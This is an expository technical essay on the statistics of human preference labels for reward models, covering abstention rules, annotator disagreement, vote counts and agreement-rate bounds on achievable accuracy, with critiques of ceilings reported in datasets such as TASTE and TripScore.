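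Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but their result is weaker evidence for this than it appears because it concerns majorities within a fixed panel. Under the Luce model, the chance that a newly drawn reader ranks one response above another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the preference probabilities contain no cycles and an optimal scoring function exists. Cycles appear in the panel's majorities because a few labellers are a noisy sample of the population. The theorem is a good reason not to treat the majority of three labels as the truth about a pair, but an argument against scoring functions would have to show cycles in η itself, as in the Condorcet example.

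### Declining to rank a pair

So far, the rule has had to rank every pair. Suppose it may also abstain, for example by passing the pair to a human reviewer. Let a wrong ranking cost 1, a correct one cost nothing and abstaining cost c. For a given pair, the best ranking has an expected cost of min(η, 1 − η), so the rule should abstain when this exceeds c and rank the pair otherwise. The proof is the same as before with a third option, and the lowest achievable average cost becomes

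E[ min(η, 1 − η, c) ].

Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after Chow's early work on machines that recognise printed characters. If c is one half or more, abstaining is never worthwhile, because a coin toss has no greater expected loss. The table applies the rule to the four earlier pairs.

| Cost of abstaining | Pairs that the rule ranks | Error on ranked pairs | Average cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
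| 0.5 | all four | 28.75% | 0.2875 |
| 0.3 | η = 0.95 and 0.80 | 12.5% | 0.2125 |
| 0.1 | η = 0.95 | 5% | 0.0875 |

Accuracy on the ranked pairs rises from 71.25% to 87.5% and then to 95% only because the rule abstains on the harder pairs, with no new information about the readers. Accuracy for a system that can abstain is therefore hard to interpret without the share of pairs it ranked.

Abstaining usually requires more knowledge of η than ranking does. Applying Chow's rule requires knowing only whether η is below c, above 1 − c, or in between, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With c = 0.2, for example, the rule ranks a first whether η is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge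 of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But a model that is accurate enough for ranking may still be too inaccurate for abstaining. If it gives the pair about the sky a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.70, it ranks the pair correctly but fails to abstain when it should.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, instead have the rule abstain when the two items are close together as inputs, whatever the value of η. They do this because many practical scoring functions change only gradually as the input changes, so they can't reliably separate nearly identical items, and without abstention there are no useful guarantees for such functions. However, closeness is a poor guide to whether readers disagree. Two answers to a sum may differ in one digit, with everybody preferring the correct one, while two very different poems may split readers evenly.

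Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, shows how the penalty for abstaining affects the average loss. Without abstention, the loss was 8.33%. With a distance threshold of 0.7, it was 8.25% when the penalty was 0.1 and 11.20% when the penalty was 0.5. From these figures we can calculate that the rule abstained on about 7% of pairs and would have got roughly 11% of those wrong. Abstaining on them therefore reduced the loss slightly at a penalty of 0.1 and increased it substantially at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the rule abstained on about 59% of pairs and would have got just under 10% of those wrong, so the loss was higher than without abstention even at a penalty of 0.1. The pairs the rule rejected as too close were only a little harder than average.

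### When one mistake is worse than the other

The threshold of one half also assumes that both possible mistakes are equally costly. Let k(a) be the cost of ranking a first when the reader prefers b, and k(b) the cost of ranking b first when the reader prefers a. The expected costs of the two decisions are (1 − η)k(a) and ηk(b), so the rule should rank a first when

η > k(a) / ( k(a) + k(b) ).

When the two losses are equal, the threshold is again one half. Now suppose that the three readers in ten who prefer the long answer about the sky feel strongly about it, so that disappointing one of them is four times as bad as disappointing one of the other seven. Then k(a) = 4 and k(b) = 1, and the threshold is 0.8. Ranking the short answer first has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and ranking the long one first has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The long answer should therefore come first,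 even though most readers prefer the short one. This ranking would have an error rate of 70% against fresh labels, so it would look like a mistake in an evaluation that only counted disagreements.

If the rule can also abstain at a loss of c, it should do so when both rankings have an expected loss above c, which happens when η lies between c/k(b) and 1 − c/k(a). With c = 0.5 in the example, this range runs from 0.5 to 0.875. The pair about the sky falls inside it, so abstaining gives a lower expected loss than either ranking. The range is no longer centred on one half, because the rule requires much stronger evidence to put the short answer first than to put the long one first.

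The loss from a mistake can also vary from pair to pair. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, measure regret as the true reward lost by choosing a response other than the best one. (This is simpler than the regret in the robot and delivery experiments, which compared whole sequences of actions.) With two responses, choosing the worse one loses the gap between their rewards, which is almost nothing when the responses are nearly equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the higher reward is also the one most readers prefer, so minimizing lost reward and minimizing expected disagreements lead to the same decision on every pair. The two measures can still rank two imperfect reward models differently. Suppose one model reverses three pairs with gaps of 0.2 and another reverses a single pair with a gap of 1, and all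 the pairs are equally frequent. The first model loses less reward, 0.6 against 1. Each of its reversals adds |2η − 1|, or about 0.10, to the expected number of disagreements, while the second model's reversal adds about 0.46. The first model is therefore better on both measures, although it has three times as many pairs in the wrong order. If it reversed five such pairs instead of three, the two models would lose equal reward, but the first would add slightly more expected disagreements, about 0.50 against 0.46.

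## Why labels near 50/50 stay unpredictable

A pair with an η of exactly one half adds more to the error floor than a pair with any other η. No reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the two responses can predict the next label on such a pair better than a coin toss.

The error is irreducible only for models limited to those inputs. A model that also had information about the judge might predict the same label well, and a differently worded question might produce a different η. Collecting more votes changes neither the inputs nor the question, so it leaves the error unchanged.

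### What more votes can do

Votes do help to find out what η is. Suppose n randomly drawn people each vote once on a pair whose η is above one half, and a project takes the majority's choice as the better response. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives

P(the majority does not pick the better response) ≤ e^(−2n(η − 1/2)²).

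The right-hand side is at most 5% when n is at least ln 20 / (2(η − 1/2)²), which is about 1.5 divided by the square of the preference margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes required. The inequality holds for any independent votes, but the exact binomial calculation gives smaller vote counts.

| η | Votes that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees are enough | Smallest odd number that is enough | Error on the next label when η is known |
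|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 38 | 17 | 30% |
| 0.55 | 600 | about 270 | 45% |
| 0.50 | no majority to find | no majority to find | 50% |

At η = 0.7, 15 votes miss the 95% target by about a thousandth of a percentage point. At η = 0.51, the guarantee requires about 15,000 votes. Even after collecting that many and learning which response most people prefer, a project would still mispredict the next person's choice 49% of the time.

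Datasets that keep several votes per pair often have only three to five, which is too few to tell a nearly even pair from one with a clear preference. With three votes, the majority picks the better response 78% of the time when η is 0.7 and 57% of the time when η is 0.55. Even when four people choose at random, they all agree one time in eight.

This affects projects that try to remove close contests. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns votes into soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, and discards pairs with exactly even votes. With four votes and no ties, this rule would discard only 37.5% of pairs with an η of 0.5 and 26% of pairs with an η of 0.7. The remaining pairs with an η of 0.5 would enter the training data with a soft label of 0.75 or 1 for whichever response happened to win.

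### What extra information can do

A rule can always ignore extra information, so the information can lower the floor but never raise it. A short proof shows when it lowers the floor. Let z be extra information known before the prediction, such as the annotator's age group or what the user wanted the answer for. Write η(z) for the probability that a judgement favours a, given the prompt, the pair and z. Averaging η(z) over the values z can take for this pair gives η.

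The lowest possible error on a pair is min(t, 1 − t), where t is the probability that a wins. As a graph, this function is a tent. It rises in a straight line to one half at t = 1/2 and then falls in a straight line. A tent is concave, and Jensen's inequality says that the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average. So

E[ min(η(z), 1 − η(z)) ] ≤ min(η, 1 − η).

This holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over pairs, which is the error floor.

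How predictable a label is can depend on whether the model uses information about who gave it. Suppose two equally large groups judge a pair, and people choose a with probability 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. The pooled η is 0.5, so a rule that ignores the group is wrong half the time. A rule that uses the group ranks a first for one and b first for the other, and is wrong 10% of the time.

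A rough guess about the group also helps. If the guess is right three times out of four, a person who seems to belong to the group that favours a will choose a with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the lowest possible error rate is 30%. Even with perfect knowledge of the group, an error rate of 10% would remain because choices vary within each group. Only further information about the individuals or the occasion could reduce it.

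Much information about annotators does not improve ranking decisions, however. The minimum error, min(η, 1 − η), is linear on each side of η = 1/2, so knowing the annotator information z leaves the average minimum error unchanged if every η(z) lies on the same side. For example, if two equally sized groups choose a with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the pooled η is 0.75 and the minimum error is 25%. With the group known, the errors are 10% and 40%, which also average 25%. Knowing the group improves the probabilities, but a still ranks first for both groups, so no decision changes.

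It is unclear how much developers can gain from this in practice. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned a separate representation of each person. Participants talked to these two models, a generic model and one with a description of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personalised one was only slightly better than the pooled one.

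This experiment compared models in conversation and did not measure the error floor, so it can't show that knowing who people are does little to predict their choices. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, which may not be enough to learn someone's tastes, and those tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues give another possible reason. Participants wrote their own prompts, and people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled data can already infer some of a person's preferences from the prompt. In the notation above, z adds less information when x already contains part of it.

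In the same study, GPT-4o played the part of each participant, using their profile. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. So some of the variation in judgements was predictable, but GPT-4o could not predict it from the profiles.

### Asking a different question

Extra information gives the predictor more inputs without changing the labels. If annotators see different material or are asked to judge something different, however, their labels change, and so does η. Jensen's inequality does not cover changes to η, so the floor may rise or fall.

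In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed people's choices while keeping the goal the same. They used a delivery game like the one in the earlier work on regret. Each move costs 1, a coin is worth 1, and reaching the destination is worth 50. Suppose a van starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it takes a detour, moving two steps away and collecting a coin on each. In another it takes two steps towards the destination. The detour has the higher partial return, 0 against −2, but the van can then earn at most 43 more points, against 47 after the direct route. The detour is therefore the better answer to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the direct route is the better answer to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A person who knows the rules perfectly can choose a different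 clip for each question without being inconsistent.

All the participants learned the rules of the game first. The researchers then tried three ways of steering them:

- Displaying each clip's partial return or regret beside it, with around 40 people in each condition, moved choices clearly towards whichever number was on the screen. The researchers never told participants to use the number.
- Training people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each condition, also had a clear effect. When the researchers then moved participants to an unfamiliar game, the training in partial return still worked but the training in regret did not, possibly because it tired people out.
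- Rewording the question, with nine people in each condition, had a smaller effect. The shift was statistically significant for the question about immediate outcomes but not for the one about decision-making.

In a version of the game where tunnels moved the van at random, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" produced a significant shift towards regret, although the researchers had designed the question to encourage a different way of judging. Even a small change in wording can therefore affect η in ways that are hard to foresee.

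People trained to use partial return followed it closely, which made their choices more orderly, but the reward functions learned from those choices led to worse behaviour in the game than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the fact that partial return can leave the underlying rewards ambiguous. Changing the question to lower the error floor is worthwhile only if the new question still asks what the developer wants to know.

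Judges comparing chat responses often lack relevant information about the user. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write follow-up questions and answers that supplied such details, and showed them to the judges. Agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points between human judges and by roughly 3 to 10 between language model judges.

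The evaluators themselves received the details and so made different judgements, which is not the same as conditioning on z. Without the details, each evaluator has to imagine a user, and two evaluators may imagine different ones. The instructions also changed, because evaluators who saw the details had to check whether each response met each stated need. This checklist may have produced some of the extra agreement.

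There is a lot of room for such improvements. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information, with some queries in more than one category.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs on which annotators had disagreed to find out why. They used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each with four annotators, and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, each with three to five. They also obtained and released the individual HelpSteer2 scores, including those for high-disagreement pairs, which the public version had left out.

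A pair counted as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Chance could explain many of these splits. If every pair had an η of 0.9 and ties weren't allowed, at least one of four annotators would dissent on 34% of pairs. Chance is a weaker explanation for the pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

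The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. The table shows how common each one was. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
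| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that underspecified prompts and stylistic features such as verbosity and complexity influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that individual taste explains most disagreement better than annotator error does. Sensible people might differ, for example, over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. They might also differ over two responses to a request to pretend to be a database server, where one model introduced itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt.

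The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask annotators for their reasons. They also coded only pairs that divided annotators. Since almost any two responses differ in length, verbosity might be nearly as common in pairs on which everyone agreed. When three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The "errors" class refers to mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed but forgiven.

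### How models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models give smaller reward gaps to pairs that divided annotators. One model, trained to predict the aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, had an average gap of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.86 on pairs where most annotators called the pair a tie. On strongly divided pairs the average gap was 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

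They also measured how well the size of the gap identifies strongly divided pairs. With their Bradley–Terry reward models, a randomly drawn divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly drawn agreed pair between 44% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. For two larger reward models from other developers, the figures were 49% and 40%. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not fix this.

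When two responses have equal scores, it is hard to tell whether everyone finds them equally good or half the readers strongly prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that gives each response an average reward and a spread. The model treats a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference is zero, so that η is one half whatever the spread. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts ties from 95% of annotators. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts ties from 13% and a strong preference for each response from 31%.

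This model identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It predicted annotators' choices with 66.4% and 68.4% accuracy, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The theory leads us to expect this, because knowing that a pair is divided doesn't help predict which side the next annotator will take. That knowledge can improve the stated probability, or help decide when a system should abstain, without improving the ranking.

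Language models acting as judges also picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, a judge that could declare ties named a winner in 73.1% of agreed pairs, 73.8% of divided pairs and 76.0% of strongly divided ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 65.0%. Picking a winner on a 50/50 pair is not an error in itself, but the judge tended to favour one side. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should have complied with a risky request, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A benchmark that uses such a judge therefore penalises models for refusing these requests, even though annotators disagree about whether refusing is right.

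### Mistakes and real disagreement

Occasional slips cannot produce an even split among people who share a preference. If everyone prefers a and one vote in ten is a slip, a still gets 90% of the votes. Their votes could split close to 50/50 only if they were practically guessing. A near-even split therefore means that people hold different views, have no view, or are judging different things.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that raters often have no view. It examines the 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. It classifies 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion but had to answer, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

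These proportions apply only to unstable ratings, because the researchers selected only unstable cases. They also classified the cases partly by content, counting bland exchanges as ones that nobody could have an opinion about. The finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude is therefore close to true by definition.

Their work with PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, provides stronger evidence that wording matters. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. The researchers also report inconsistencies among annotators who pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation.

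More votes may not average away this kind of noise. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the pattern is real, a larger sample of the same annotators gives a more precise estimate of an η that partly reflects unstable answers.

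The evidence for real disagreement is strongest when competent annotators disagree in predictable ways. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes experts who disagreed about the safety of mental health AI, and attributes this to their different clinical philosophies. It also cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which annotators' demographics systematically predicted disagreement. Demographics would not predict random mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise separates systematic variation from random variation. A model can learn only the systematic part, so that is the only part z can predict.

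Stable, predictable disagreement between annotators does not prove that they hold different values. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may repeat the same answers and pass a consistency check. A personalised model would then represent the effect of a vague instruction as a difference in taste. Clearer instructions would address the cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same item works differently in different groups.

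A reversal on a second showing also doesn't prove that the rater made a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a person's judgements can vary with their state during annotation. If so, a record of the annotation conditions could serve as another z, and some apparently random reversals would become predictable.

Projects often have to choose between these readings before they have such evidence, and the choice affects which labels they keep. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels that it classifies as logically inconsistent. It models disagreement only where the order of the responses stays the same, as when one annotator calls a pair "good" and "normal" and another calls it "good" and "bad", so it excludes disputes over which response is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on pairs where people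 called one response "much better", because weaker preferences changed too much when the labelling was repeated. Leaving out contested judgements makes the remaining labels easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the omitted judgements were wrong.

Asking even a few readers the same question again can rule out some explanations for their disagreement. If every reader has a 30% chance of picking the long answer about the sky each time, the chance that all three who chose it would choose it again is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three do, and they don't remember their first answers, they probably have a stable preference for it, and information about who they are could help predict their next choice.

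## Measuring the error floor in real preference data

Calculating the error floor directly requires the preference probability η of every pair in the test set. Estimating η takes dozens or hundreds of votes per pair, which few projects can collect. Two votes per pair are enough to bound the error floor using the agreement rate A, the probability that two independently drawn annotators choose the same response. The bounds are usually stated for the best possible accuracy, or ceiling, which is one minus the error floor.

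### Bounds from the agreement rate

Write m = |2η − 1|, which is twice the preference margin. It is 0 for an evenly split pair and 1 for a unanimous one. Two annotators agree on a pair with probability η² + (1 − η)², which equals (1 + m²)/2. The optimal decision matches a new label with probability (1 + m)/2. Averaging over pairs gives

A = (1 + E[m²])/2 and best accuracy = (1 + E[m])/2.

The agreement rate therefore tells us the average of m², but the ceiling depends on the average of m. Since m lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than m², so E[m] is at least 2A − 1. And since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, E[m] is at most √(2A − 1). So

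A ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

With an agreement rate of A = 0.73, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% (46% + 27%) if annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. It is 84% if every pair has an η of 0.84, which also gives 73% agreement.

The lower bound holds because a predictor that copies another annotator's label is right with probability A, and someone who knows η can do at least as well. Agreement between annotators is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, although people often treat it as the ceiling itself. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites simulations from 2022 that showed this to be a mistake.

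InstructGPT's annotators in 2022 agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the model's actual accuracy of 72.4% was almost at this ceiling or about 11 points below it.

### Why small panels look too decisive

When a dataset has several votes per pair, it is tempting to estimate the ceiling as the average share of votes that went to the majority. This estimate is too high. Suppose five raters toss coins. They split 5–0 with probability 2/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 3–2 with probability 20/32, so the average majority share is

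(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6)/32 = 0.6875.

The true ceiling is 0.5, but the estimate from five people is higher because they can't split evenly and the calculation uses the share of whichever side happened to get more votes. The table shows the average majority share for different panel sizes.

| Raters per pair | η = 0.5 | η = 0.7 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 74.6% | 90.2% |
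| 25 | 58.1% | 70.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

The bias is largest for close pairs and shrinks slowly there. It also affects charts of annotator disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) plots the majority share for four preference datasets, one of which has three to five annotators per pair. With three annotators and no ties, the majority share is always at least two thirds, so a chart of such pairs would show clear majorities even if every label were random.

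The agreement rate does not have this problem. A panel of five contains ten pairs of raters. All ten pairs agree after a 5–0 vote, six after a 4–1 vote and four after a 3–2 vote. If the raters vote by coin toss, the share of pairs that agree averages exactly one half.

### The two ceilings in TASTE

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected professional designers' preferences between AI-generated designs. Two panels of five designers compared the outputs of four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 480 pairs per criterion. The judgements concern images, but the same statistics apply. The researchers published the vote splits and two estimates of the ceiling, 0.741 and 0.767.

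| Vote | Share of pairs in TASTE | Share if designers tossed coins | Accuracy of the model trained on TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% | 60.2% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the first ceiling, 0.741, as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four. Their formula, however, divides the larger vote count by five, which gives the average majority share. It counts each designer's own vote in the majority that the designer is supposed to predict. Coin-tossers would score 0.6875 on it, so TASTE is only about five points above pure chance. (The main text gives the chance value as 0.625, but the distribution in the appendix implies 0.6875.)

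A real leave-one-out calculation gives an overall average of 60%, not 74%. After a 5–0 vote, every designer matches the majority of the other four. After a 4–1 vote, four of the five do. After a 3–2 vote, the two designers in the minority are outvoted 3–1 by the others, and each of the other three faces a 2–2 tie. Counting a tie as half a match gives an average of 30% for these pairs.

The second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that an ideal predictor always identifies the majority after a 5–0 or 4–1 vote and has to guess after a 3–2 vote. If voters tossed coins, this method would again give a ceiling of 0.6875. The assumption is too generous for 4–1 votes, because the less popular design sometimes wins them by luck. It is too harsh for 3–2 votes, because two votes on each side cancel out and the remaining vote decides, so an ideal predictor identifies the majority with probability max(η, 1 − η),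 as it would for a single vote.

The agreement rate gives a sounder estimate. From the vote splits,

A = 0.173 + 0.6 × 0.361 + 0.4 × 0.466 = 0.576,

so the best accuracy on one new designer's choice is between 57.6% and 69.5%. The share of unanimous votes narrows this range, because it also fixes the average of m⁴. Two very different datasets would both produce the splits in TASTE, and they are the extreme cases:

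| Preference probabilities | Best accuracy on one new designer | Best accuracy on a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 53% of pairs evenly split, 47% with η = 0.79 | 63% | 70% |
| 96% of pairs with η = 0.67, 4% unanimous | 69% | 81% |

Both published ceilings are therefore too high for predicting one designer's preference. They fall within the possible range for predicting the majority preference of five designers, which the benchmark measures, but only because errors in opposite directions happen to offset each other.

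Nine existing systems agreed with the panel majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, and a small model trained on TASTE reached 61.1%. Zhu and colleagues place that model 13 points below a single designer. In either dataset in the table above, however, a sixth designer would match the majority of the other five only about 62% of the time, so the trained model is already close to a typical designer overall. It falls further behind when the panel is unanimous, where the answer should be easiest. A sixth designer would match a unanimous panel about 73% of the time, compared with the model's 65.3%.

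### Correcting for few annotators

Inoshita faced the same problem with emotion labels. GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions, has about 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, treating the vote shares as the true probabilities gives an error floor of 25.8%. NSB, a Bayesian estimator designed for small samples, gives 39.1%. The classifier Inoshita tested had an error of 38.8%, which is 13 points above the floor by the first estimate and about at the floor by the second.

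Inoshita's main correction is an empirical Bayes method, which uses the whole dataset to interpret the few votes on each item. It first estimates how common near-unanimous and divided items are, and then moves each item's vote shares towards what is typical. A simple version for preference pairs assumes that η follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β fitted to all the pairs. If k of n people chose response a, the estimate of η is

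(k + α)/(n + α + β).

Suppose the fit gives α = β = 2, which corresponds to an agreement rate of 60%. A 3–0 vote then gives an estimate of 5/7, or 0.71, instead of 1, and a 2–1 vote gives 4/7, or 0.57, instead of 0.67. The ceiling is the average of max(η, 1 − η) over the values of η that remain plausible after the vote, so it can't be calculated from the estimates alone.

The result still depends on the assumed distribution. A single curve may fit a dataset poorly if some items are nearly unanimous and others evenly divided, so Inoshita combines several. But a few votes per item may not be enough to determine which combination is right, as the two possible versions of TASTE show. Even when Inoshita reduced the task to yes-or-no questions about each emotion, the estimated floor was 2.7% with raw shares, 3.7% with a beta distribution and 11.2% with NSB.

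Splitting the annotators avoids a different error. If the same votes set the ceiling and serve as test labels, chance patterns in them affect both. Inoshita estimates the floor from half of each item's annotators and scores the classifier on the other half. The leave-one-out calculation for TASTE similarly uses four designers' votes to predict the fifth's. The result, 60%, is a cautious estimate of the ceiling for predicting one new designer's vote, because someone who knew η would do at least as well as someone who had seen four votes.

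Recording errors need another correction, whose direction depends on whether the goal is to estimate the best accuracy on the intended judgements or on the recorded labels. For preference labels, a flip rate of ε multiplies m by 1 − 2ε. If the best accuracy on recorded labels is 75% and 5% of labels are flipped, removing the flips raises E[m] from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9, and the best accuracy on the intended judgements is 77.8%. If the test labels contain the same errors, 75% remains the right ceiling for the test. Inoshita estimates noise by comparing how annotators behave across many items, but warns that a few votes per item aren't enough to fully separate noise from real ambiguity.

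Because of these uncertainties, Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds under the most conservative combination of methods. The claim that at least about a third of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible met this standard. Inoshita could not determine whether the classifier had reached the floor.

### Which label the model has to match

The calculations for TASTE gave a higher ceiling for a majority of five designers than for one designer. This happens in any dataset, because a majority vote is easier to predict than a single judgement. The table shows how often an ideal predictor would match different kinds of test label.

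| Test label | η = 0.55 | η = 0.70 | η = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new judgement | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 57% | 78% | 97% |
| Majority of five | 59% | 84% | 99% |
| Three judges, unanimous votes only | 65% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Five judges, unanimous votes only | 73% | 99% | almost 100% |

At η = 0.7, accuracy rises from 70% to 99% without any improvement in the predictor. In the last row, however, the test keeps only 17% of such pairs, so the score doesn't measure accuracy on the other 83%. When a dataset mixes close and clear pairs, keeping only unanimous votes also removes a larger share of the close ones, which raises the ceiling further.

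Removing ties or weak preferences can also raise the highest achievable accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on "much better" judgements. In its small repeat study, people chose the same response again in 73.9% of these cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Accuracy on that test can't be compared with accuracy on a test that includes slight preferences.

It also matters who supplies the labels. *Whose Gold?* compared the labels of two crowdworkers and two experts on each pair in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could explain much of this disagreement, so it is not strong evidence that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. If both groups had an η of 0.82 on every pair and never declared ties, they would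 name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. A fairer test would compare the 9.2% rate with the rate for two sets of annotators from the same group.

Some other evidence also suggests that the groups differ. Three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. If a team reports only its judge's "agreement with humans", the result could therefore differ by several points depending on whether the team hired crowd workers or experts.

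### Agreement rates in recent datasets

Few recent projects publish enough information to calculate a ceiling. The table gives the ranges for three that do, and for the expert labels from the older MultiPref.

| Dataset | Annotators | Agreement rate | Best accuracy on one new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE (2026) | Five designers per pair | 57.6% | 57.6% to 69.5% |
| TripScore (2025) | Three travel experts per pair | 71.7% | 71.7% to 83.9% |
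| TaP (2025) | Several people, 300 samples | Just under 80% | About 80% to 89% |
| MultiPref, experts only | Two experts per pair | 49.9% | 49.9% to 66.6% |

The rates for TripScore and MultiPref include a third possible answer, so two people answering at random would agree only a third of the time. The lower bound is still A, but with K possible answers the upper bound becomes

(1 + √((K − 1)(KA − 1)))/K.

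With K = 2, this is the earlier formula. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate a "human reliability ceiling". In that study, 203 travel experts compared 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. The experts could also say that neither plan was satisfactory. The formula gives a ceiling of 83.9%, assuming every pair is equally difficult. If some pairs are clear and others close, the true ceiling is lower.

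Qu and colleagues checked their model by predicting how often all three experts would agree. It predicted about 59%, and the actual rate was 59.0%. We can learn little from this check about whether the pairs were equally difficult, because with two possible answers, the probability that three annotators agree is always (3A − 1)/2, where A is the probability that two annotators agree, whatever the mixture of easy and hard pairs. With three possible answers, the probability also depends on how often all three experts gave different answers, which happened on only about 3% of pairs.

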